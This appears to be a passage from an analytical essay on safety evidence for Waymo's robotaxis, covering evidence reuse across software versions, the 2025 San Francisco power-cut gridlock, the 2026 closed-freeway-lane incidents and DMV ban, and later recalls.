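The belief must also hold "however safe the old one really is". Suppose the engineers believe only that versions built by their new method are usually safer than versions built by the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows that, beyond a certain point, more clean driving by the old version then lowers confidence in the new one, because the old version starts to look exceptionally safe and the new one may well not match it.

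The stronger belief is easiest to justify when engineers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else. Salako and his co-authors also apply it to bug fixes, but with less confidence, since a fix can introduce new bugs. The belief seems even harder to justify when engineers retrain a neural network, because retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting.

Evidence can also carry over when the roads change but the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car moving from winter driving to easier summer driving in the same city. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. They leave changes to the software for later work.

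Waymo could not have used this argument to count its city miles towards freeway driving, because freeways are not plausibly "no worse" than city streets. When the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

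All these calculations also assume a record without failures. Bishop and his co-authors accept that a single early mishap would destroy the confidence their method had built up. They add that repairs to a machine-learning system may not make it safer, since the failure rate might go up and down from one fix to the next.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describe what followed:

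1. Traffic signals went dark across a large part of the city.
2. Waymo's cars treated them as four-way stops, as the company had designed them to, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.
3. Some cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go.
4. So many asked at once that a backlog built up. Cars stood waiting at junctions or in the middle of them, and other drivers had to swerve around them.
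5. Police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home.
6. Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At the usual ten requests a minute, a car hardly waits. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes.

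Each part of the system contributed something:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Driving software | Handled most dark signals, but sometimes asked for confirmation and blocked the road while it waited |
| Remote staff | Could not keep up with requests from across the city |
| Traffic equipment | Many signals failed at the same time, so many cars needed help at once |
| Public authorities | Police kept junctions moving by hand, and the city asked people to stay off the streets |

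Waymo considers the power cut and the dark signals the main causes of the gridlock. That is plausible, though its waiting cars made the gridlock worse. The company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. To foresee the backlog, engineers would have had to ask, as in the ferry's hazard analysis, what happens if a confirmation arrives late, and then how many cars might need one at once.

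Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This moves some decisions from people to software, so it needs testing as a change to how the cars drive. The cars also come to depend on the outage information, and if it arrives late, they may request human help again just when most of them need it.

Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who study autonomous vehicle safety, told Reuters (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2025) that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman said an earthquake would have been a problem. Their proposal fits the evidence well, because the weakness came from the number of cars rather than from any single car.

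### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up despite signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 of its cars. In the United States, a recall can consist of a software update, with no need to take the cars to a garage. Waymo released an update and began returning to freeways in July. The new incidents came in the autumn:

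| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass patrol cars that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo limits where its cars may drive, to keep them away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
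| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere |

The dates come from AutoSpies, Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's filings. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

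The driving software was the main cause. In its June filing, Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Training on more pictures of cones might fix the first problem but not the second, in which a car may have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway.

Neither Waymo nor the DMV mentions remote staff in its public statements. Such staff could hardly have prevented a car from entering a closed lane. At 65 miles per hour a car covers 29 metres a second, so if a person needed ten seconds to notice and react, the car would travel 290 metres in that time.

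Cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles marked the closures, and neither Waymo nor the DMV has blamed the markings. Their one limitation was that a car had to detect and interpret them. A reliable live list of closures would have given the software a second source of information, as the outage information does for traffic signals that have lost power.

Public authorities had little direct control over the cars. On Interstate 280, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic so that someone could clear debris. Several had to block the Waymo car with their vehicles before it stayed back, and the patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident. The DMV could act more effectively because rules it adopted in April allowed it to restrict part of a company's service. Its ban covers freeways but not city streets.

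Waymo's own limit of 6 November, meant to keep its cars out of closed lanes, failed within three days. It required the company to know where the closed lanes were, and the cars had failed to recognise them. The ban on all freeways does not require that knowledge, because freeways stay in the same place.

None of this shows up in Waymo's safety record. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling in the federal data, but a fleet's crash rate can fall while it endangers road workers.

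### The November recalls

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and kept its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The second concerned police officers directing traffic. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. The company began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

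Waymo says this was the only collision it has linked to the fault. A few months without a second one would therefore be weak evidence that the update works. Better evidence would come from recreating the scene in simulation and on a test track, hiding the officer for different lengths of time and behind different vehicles. The news reports of the filing describe the fault and the dates but not Waymo's tests.

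An earlier fix shows why those tests matter. In November 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing lights. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, at least five of them after the company said it had fixed the problem. Waymo filed a recall in December. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees recalls, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

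Waymo released both the school-bus update and the July freeway update before it became clear that they had not solved the problem. Either may still have been an improvement. The formula for carrying over evidence requires an update to be no worse than the version before it, and an update can meet that requirement while leaving the original fault largely in place.

In both cases, people outside the company supplied much of the evidence. The school district kept its own count, and a video of the car on Interstate 280 drew more than 3.3 million views. Such evidence doesn't depend on the cars detecting their own mistakes, but it is available only after release and only where someone is watching.

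California's ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't said publicly how much evidence that will take. Miles driven would be a poor measure, since most freeway miles contain no closure. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to encounter 3,000 closures without wrongly entering one to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo can gather some of this evidence now, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. But each time a specialist takes over near a closure, someone will have to judge what the car would have done alone.
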